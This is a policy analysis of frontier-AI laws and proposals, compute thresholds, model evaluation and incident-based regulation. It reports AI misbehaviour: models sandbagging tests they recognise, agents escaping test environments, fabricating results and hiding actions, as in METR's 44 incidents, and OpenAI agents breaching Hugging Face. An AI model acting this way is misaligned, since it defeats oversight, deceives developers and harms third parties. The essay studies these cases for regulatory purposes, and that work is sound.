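Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and that a strong model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can fall outside all three state laws. Because of the revenue threshold, a startup that had raised billions of dollars to train models but had not yet sold anything would have only the lighter duties in California, although it could easily cross Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold.

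New York's law also excludes universities doing research, and it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, a limit that SB 53 lacks. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a constitutional challenge, because American courts can strike down state laws that interfere too much with commerce between states.

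Most of these duties depend on classification in advance, so a large developer has to publish a safety framework even if none of its models has ever hurt anyone. The track record matters mainly through incident reports, and under SB 53 a report does not by itself lead to further restrictions. California's Office of Emergency Services collects the reports and will publish yearly summaries from 2027. If the summaries show a growing danger, legislators would still have to change the law to add restrictions.

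California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states can impose these fines for failing to publish or report something, and California can also fine a company for not following its own framework. Ordinary liability law governs compensation for the harm itself. Fines of this size are unlikely to worry a company that spends billions of dollars a year on research, although the publicity might.

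According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an incident under the California and New York laws generally requires actual harm, such as a death, an injury or loss of property, though the laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and did no lasting damage, its developer might not have to report it. Unlike New York's dog law, these laws would leave many such warnings unrecorded.

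### Trusting and verifying

In *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment considers how California should carry out SB 53, a year after it passed. The group presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and gives public bodies some power to check on them.

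The checking is the weaker half so far. The Carnegie group concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Basic questions remain open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident information. The group still regards the law as a critical first step. Some of the group's members have since joined the AI industry, including Ball, who was an adviser, and one of the writers, who now works at Anthropic.

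The law firm Akerman similarly says that neither of the older laws, California's and New York's, has a clear way to establish whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois wants audits to fill that gap. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

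An Illinois auditor will check whether a company keeps to its own standards, so a company with a demanding framework could fail while one that promised very little passed. Audits make existing promises more reliable, but they don't strengthen a weak framework. The audit duties also start late, on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whereas the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026.

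Supporters of these laws can answer that the duties were meant to be modest. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument resembles Casper and colleagues' case for process rules. People who disagree about most other AI policy can accept a law like SB 53 because it commits the state to so little.

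### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further, and Anthropic had privately circulated a fourth. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three from Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. All three would therefore classify models in advance, but they differ in who must prove what before a release.

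**The FRONTIER Act** began as a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its duties depended on the developer's size, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed. ArcaMax reported that an earlier draft had set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

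Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. It keeps a power to block dangerous models and relies on independent organisations to evaluate them, but contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would create a licensing system for advanced models. Independent organisations would verify the models, and developers would need approval before releasing them. As with new medicines, the government could keep a model off the market without having to prove that it is dangerous.

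**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as supervisors work inside large banks. The evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow.

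The draft's rules depend mostly on what a model is, but its sponsors argue for them by citing models' track record. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer also cites recent incidents. The draft would also apply after harm occurs, making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

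**Anthropic's draft**, which Politico published on October 16, sets the hardest test for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would periodically assess a company and its frontier models. They would have 72 hours after each assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

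The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but requires a "foreseeable and material" risk and does not mention imminence. The omission could matter a great deal if, for example, tests suggested that a new model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, but nobody knew of a group planning to do so. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to argue that the danger was imminent, which might be impossible until they had found an attacker. A strict enough imminence requirement would make a law that classifies in advance work much like one that waits for harm.

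Officials would also have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft requires the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of allowing it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, and the Commerce Department could never set its own standards for what counts as safe.

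There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. The administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, and a company in that position has good reason to want an independent decision. But a court could review an order soon after officials issued it, which would protect companies against arbitrary decisions without leaving a suspect model in use while the case is argued. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

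None of the proposals will take effect soon. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would apply 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, companies would not face them until the middle of 2028. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, which Jacobs describes as limited to a "serious and immediate danger". Officials would have to rely on those powers to deal with a newly dangerous model until the rest of the law applied.

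## Do compute and capability thresholds catch the dangerous models?

Any threshold can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a measure that tracks danger more closely can reduce both at once. The harm from a false alarm depends on the duties the threshold triggers, and the harm from a miss depends on what the model can do.

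### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added in the same post that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026).

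California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. California requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, but a Claude model below the threshold does not count as one, however capable it is. Anthropic may still be covered, because the definition published by the California Department of Technology counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun to train a single model above the threshold. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework. A company that built equally capable models without ever crossing the threshold would have none of these duties.

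Kaplan did not name the models, so the disclosure does not show that the most dangerous ones fell below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, points out that Anthropic may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP for Claude Mythos and the related Claude Fable. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. If both models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the threshold caught the models that worried people most and missed some that were very good but less worrying. That would be a respectable result for a crude filter, but partly a lucky one, because nobody chose 10^26 by estimating how much compute it takes to produce a model with dangerous hacking ability.

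Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, yet calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if companies use much of their compute on experiments that make the final training run more efficient. A compute threshold counts the final run but leaves out most of these experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would count both. This is an argument for their threshold, though they could not have made it from public figures in 2025.

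### How quickly a fixed threshold drifts

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, an equally capable one built *t* years later needs:

10^26 ÷ 6^t

This falls to 10^25 when 6^t equals 10, after about 1.29 years, or 15 months. The rate is uncertain, so it is worth comparing with a slower one.

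| Years later | Compute for the same ability, if efficiency improves sixfold a year | If it improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The United States first adopted the 10^26 figure in October 2023, a little over three years before Kaplan's post. At the faster rate, a developer could now use less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that would have needed 10^26 FLOP then. That is not far above the level at which the European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. Even at the slower rate, the newer model would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

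An average rate may not hold for every ability, and a method that saves compute in a very large training run may save less in a small one. Nesov's guesses about Anthropic's models give an example. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, then a developer with those methods could build a similar model with 10^26 FLOP. That model would be exactly at the American threshold, a few months after the original was well above it.

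New designs can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes several, including Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. The lawyers expect more efficient models to make the thresholds in existing laws obsolete.

### Ability that the count leaves out

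Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds depends on more compute lowering a model's loss, and lower loss bringing more abilities. Reinforcement learning weakens the second link, because it can add abilities without lowering the pre-training loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives the figures. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. Judging by loss alone, GPT-4.5 should have been much stronger than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

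A law can count the compute used in reinforcement learning, as the EU AI Act does. But later training has usually been a small share of total compute, so counting it would move a model only slightly closer to the threshold, even where that training accounted for much of the improvement.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty because their results improve when users let them compute for longer on each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that covering this extra compute would require a very broad reading of the AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training". Legislators could add the compute used in answering to the total, but the amounts are too small to matter. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If it reasons for a million tokens about one problem, it uses 2 × 10^17 operations, which is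 one fifty-millionth of the Act's 10^25 threshold. An attacker could pay for a hundred times that much reasoning without noticeably changing the total.

Caputo also thought the compute threshold would matter more in practice than the AI Act's wording suggests. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but its staff is limited, and a threshold helps them decide which models to examine. That works while a few well-known companies lead the field. If better training methods let many more companies produce frontier models, officials can no longer rely on a general sense of which ones matter.

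The cheapest way for a developer to stay under a compute threshold may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with a model that has a trillion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 4.2 × 10^23. The total is about 2.4 × 10^24, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold. This total includes the compute used to generate the text, as the preamble of the AI Act does, but excludes the far larger amount used to train the stronger model. The smaller model may not gain all of the stronger model's abilities, but Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that distillation can produce powerful abilities with a fraction of the usual compute.

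New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a model above its compute and cost thresholds. California's law has no such clause. A distillation clause brings these models under the law, but enforcing it requires knowing where a developer's training data came from, which is harder to establish than how many chips the developer rented.

### False alarms

Critics fault compute thresholds for covering too little and for covering too much, and some make both complaints. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. He also worried that the focus on large models risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but mostly requires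 disclosure. He seems to have objected less to using a crude threshold than to attaching heavy duties to one.

A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October 2026 classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the bill that month, writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

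Kaplan's disclosure four days later casts doubt on the hundredfold gap. If Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, some leading models are above the proposed line by less than a factor of ten. Raising the line to 10^27, where Sacks places the frontier, would have excluded most of the Claude models of 2026.

Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a final training run of 10^25 FLOP at $7 million in 2024. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, that run now costs about $3.5 million, which many startups can afford. The independent assessments in Anthropic's draft could be a serious expense for a startup with thirty employees.

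Much of this dispute is about what a threshold is supposed to find. Sacks wants it to pick out the leading companies, so it should rise as they use more compute. Someone worried about a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, wants it to fall as algorithms improve. On this second view, drift does not produce false alarms, because the models above a fixed line are more capable each year and so more likely to deserve attention. A rising threshold makes sense only if society's defences improve about as fast as the models do. They may, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find flaws, but a regulator cannot tell that from the compute count.

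Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers might stop training just short of the threshold and sell worse models, more prone to error and bias, to avoid regulation. This seems unlikely where crossing the threshold only means more paperwork, since a better model is worth far more than the paperwork costs. It becomes plausible where the consequences are severe. A US Treasury rule in force since January 2025 prohibits certain American investments in Chinese companies if they involve an AI system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The rule uses training compute to determine whether a deal is legal, although Heim and Koessler would use such a crude measure only for light and provisional duties.

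### Lowering, combining and updating

Supporters of compute thresholds have several replies to the evidence that they miss dangerous models. The simplest is to lower the threshold. Moving it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would have covered any 2026 Claude model trained with an amount of compute between the two. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, this change offsets only 15 months of efficiency gains. The threshold would then have to drop again, covering more startups each time.

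Adding a test of company size, as California does, deals with much of Sacks's objection, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged this in the law, writing that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and could require further legislation.

A law can also use a developer's size to bring models under regulation. If it covered every capable model from a large developer, whatever its training compute, it would have covered the Claude models that Kaplan described. California considered something close to this. One of the changes that the bill's sponsors made to answer opponents was to exclude models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

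The same changes made the law harder to update. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. In the final version, the Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations once a year, beginning by January 1, 2027, and legislators must pass a new law to adopt them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the annual review as a way to keep the law from covering more developers as computing gets cheaper. After Kaplan's disclosure, the reviewers have to worry at least as much about models the law no longer covers.

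California's reviewers also have limited freedom to choose a better measure. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* says they must aim for definitions that are simple, that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria suit compute very well and a capability threshold badly, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. But Kaplan's remark about public estimates casts doubt on how well outsiders can verify compute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after the disclosure considered a figure four times lower. Outsiders who follow these models closely had put them on the wrong side of the compute threshold. Inspectors could do better with access to the company's records, which journalists and rivals don't have.

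Another possibility is to regulate by loss. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has one advantage over compute. It falls when algorithms improve, so a limit on loss would not drift in the same way. Kaplan is interested but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and that a company can shift its figure by changing its training data or the format of the test. A cap could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. And since each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not their levels. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's general ability,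 its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, all of which require testing the model.

### When models outgrow the tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

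In early 2026 this method was reaching its limit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the model could already do nearly every task in the set, that few very long tasks were left for it to fail, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a human instead of measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR, considers its software tests among the hardest available, but found it very difficult to tell strong models apart with them.

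Suppose a law had imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 24 hours. Nobody could have determined with the tests available at the time whether Opus 4.6 was far below that threshold or well above it.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR responded with a November update that added harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. So the models still fail at some things, but measurement remains a problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

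Scores also rose on older benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

A saturated test can still show that a model may be dangerous. If a model solves every hacking problem in the set, as Astra did on one of OpenAI's benchmarks, testers have good reason to worry, but they cannot tell how far its ability extends. The resulting error depends on who has the burden of proof. If safeguards apply unless testers can rule out the danger, a saturated test causes false alarms because it can no longer rule the danger out, whereas if officials must prove the danger before acting, some dangerous models will be missed.

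### What a model's failure proves

A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, better tools or more time.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting the best from a model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low-elicitation forecasts assume that nobody has optimised the prompts, the tools or the program that lets the model act as an agent, and Apollo Research treats them as conservative. A company deciding whether its model is dangerous should be interested in the high-elicitation forecasts, which take more work to produce.

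Tests can also miss a task that a model completes only rarely. If a model fails at a task in all of 100 independent attempts, its chance of success on each could still be as high as about 3%. This follows from a standard statistical rule, which divides three by the number of failures to get a rough upper limit with 95% confidence. An attacker who tried 100 times with a 3% chance each time would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule this out, testers need to make many more attempts than any attacker will, and they cannot come close to that for a popular model with millions of users.

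Tools that appear after a model is tested can make it more dangerous than the test showed. The later improvements that Heim and Koessler describe can come from users as well as developers. A finding that a model is safe may therefore stop being true, and nobody knows when. Developers can repeat their tests every few months and add safeguards if the results change, but only for models whose weights they have not published.

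A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose. Testers use invented companies and unusually tidy problems, which a capable model may recognise as artificial. More prompts and attempts do not help, because the model can deliberately fail those too. The problem gets worse as models become more capable, since the models best able to recognise a test and fake a result are the ones the threshold is meant to catch.

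Tests can also overstate ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with records of how models perform on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and a threshold based on benchmark scores could catch models that achieve much less in practice than their scores suggest.

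How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Hacking often provides one, since an attack either takes control of the machine or doesn't. Planning a long research programme does not, so the gap that Naam found may well persist there. Benchmarks are therefore likely to exaggerate the danger less for hacking than for work that depends on judgement.

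### Who runs the tests

Developers that test their own models already benefit from a clean result. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that turning test results into legal triggers would strengthen this incentive. A legal condition has to be either vague, such as the opinion of an expert panel, or specific enough for companies to manipulate. They could train a model for the test, or have it underperform to stay outside the law. Leicht did not think the best evaluations of 2025 could withstand such manipulation. Leicht also criticizes compute thresholds, and describes the AI Act's drafters as repeatedly targeting the technology of the day, which then changed.

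Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular answer, but they depend on the developer for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence was removed, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

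Evaluators are also scarce. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may force it to publish results long after a model's release or to skip some models. A law that required independent tests of every new model would need far more testers than exist. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on the developer's goodwill, but the government would also have to compete for qualified staff with companies that can pay more.

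A regulator can check a company's compute figure against its chips, but no comparable record exists of how hard the company tried to elicit a dangerous ability from its model.

### Comparing the errors

If regulators test only the models above a compute threshold, as both Transformer and Heim and Koessler recommend, they can miss a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold or because the test fails to reveal the danger. Suppose that ten dangerous models appear, that the threshold catches eight of them, and that tests reveal the danger in 90% of the models tested. Regulators would then find about seven, missing two that were never tested and about one that was tested. Testing all models would find nine, but would require testing thousands of harmless ones. Testing every capable model from a large developer, as well as every model above the threshold, would probably find close to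 nine for far less money, unless the dangerous models came from small companies.

These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a regulator can more easily find out what a compute threshold misses than what a capability test misses. It knows that models below the threshold are going unexamined, so it can estimate how fast the threshold is drifting, lower it, or test a sample of smaller models. But when testers fail to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities, its file looks the same as a safe model's, and the regulator may learn of the mistake only when somebody tests the model better or uses it to do harm.

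## What a safety record can show, and whether incidents lead to tighter rules

When a test misses a dangerous ability, regulators may still learn about it from the model's record in use. People who would wait for evidence hope that small harms will come first and reveal enough to prevent large ones. That works only if a clean record is evidence of safety and governments act when incidents occur.

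### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that no use affects any other. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is unlikely if the failure rate is high, so statisticians look for the rate at which the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves:

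p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The same limit applies when a model fails at a task in all 100 attempts, because its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show that a self-driving car was no worse, a company would need to drive this far without a death:

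3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

An adequate safety record would take much longer to build for AI models. Suppose the public will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing a new model causes a catastrophe. Ruling out a higher chance would take 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, releases without a catastrophe. If developers around the world released 50 frontier models a year, that would take 60 years.

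A shorter record can still rule out high estimates of risk. If each release had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 50 releases without one would be about 1 in 70,000, so 50 clean releases would refute that estimate. But they would leave open a risk of up to about 6% per release, far more than most people would accept for a catastrophe.

The 3,000 releases would also have to be alike, because the calculation assumes that *p* stays the same. A model with a new ability breaks that assumption. If the 101st model is the first that can help design a pathogen, the 100 before it had no chance of causing that disaster, so their record does not show whether the new model is safe.

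Counting a popular model's billions of conversations, as a developer might propose, would overstate the evidence for its safety. The conversations are not independent, because all copies of the model share the same flaws and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. Most of the conversations are also irrelevant. If only 20 users have tried to build a biological weapon with the model, and all failed, the record contains 20 relevant trials, which rule out only success rates above about 14%.

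### A record that works: self-driving cars

California regulates self-driving cars in stages. A company must test its cars with a human safety driver, then without one, before the state's Department of Motor Vehicles will permit commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company can carry paying passengers. Performance at one stage helps a company qualify for the next. Federal regulators also require operators to report crashes, including many minor ones that a human driver would not report to the police.

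Officials can take permits away after an incident. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, which shows why regulation based on safety records has to punish companies for falsifying them.

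Waymo, Cruise's main rival, now has the best safety record in the industry. It belongs to Google's parent company, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
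| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes in total, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The difference is much too large to be due to chance.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used the crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that other people can repeat them. It also raises the human crash rate to include the nearly one third of human drivers' injury crashes that the police never hear about, an adjustment that favours Waymo. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

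Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a somewhat smaller difference, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. In Austin, however, they crashed more often than human drivers. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the cars may have improved, or the two sets of figures may measure different things.

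The record is less conclusive about deaths because, unlike injuries, they are too rare to compare. Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo was no deadlier than human drivers.

The data also cover a limited set of conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in Waymo's data kept to urban roads that the company had already mapped, and the human crash rates exclude freeways. In November 2026, according to Fortune, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company, which said there had been no collisions or injuries,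 then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

Record-based regulation worked well here because officials acted on near misses and restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong. They could impose the restriction because the company already needed their permission to operate, under a rule that applied before anything had happened.

Waymo leads a driverless-car industry with hundreds of millions of miles of evidence, but it still prepares a safety case, an argument that the new software is ready, before each release. It doesn't base that decision on its record, and uses crash data only afterward to check whether the process works.

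### What frontier models lack

Self-driving cars suit this approach because they fail often enough for regulators to count the failures, and most failures are small, visible and do damage that people can repair or pay for. Regulators also know how many miles the fleet has driven and how often humans crash on the same roads. If something goes badly wrong, the company can stop the whole fleet.

Frontier models also produce many small failures, so the first sign of trouble was not a catastrophe. In May 2026 METR published a review of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, and others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had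 done.

The other features are mostly missing for AI. An agent that conceals what it has done leaves no visible evidence like a dented car, and we can't conclude much from 44 incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. Nobody knows the "human rate" for breaking out of a test environment either. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall a downloaded model or a released pathogen.

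Waymo's software changes too, but every version does the same job, which is driving passengers. Waymo also has no reason to give it dangerous new abilities. AI developers do want models that are better at finding software flaws, although the same skill makes the models better at attacking software.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking test with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

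Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, which it disclosed publicly on July 21.

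OpenAI thus took about a week to discover what its agents had done, and the victim noticed first. The company later acknowledged that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Any rule that relies on developers to report their own incidents has a serious weakness, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

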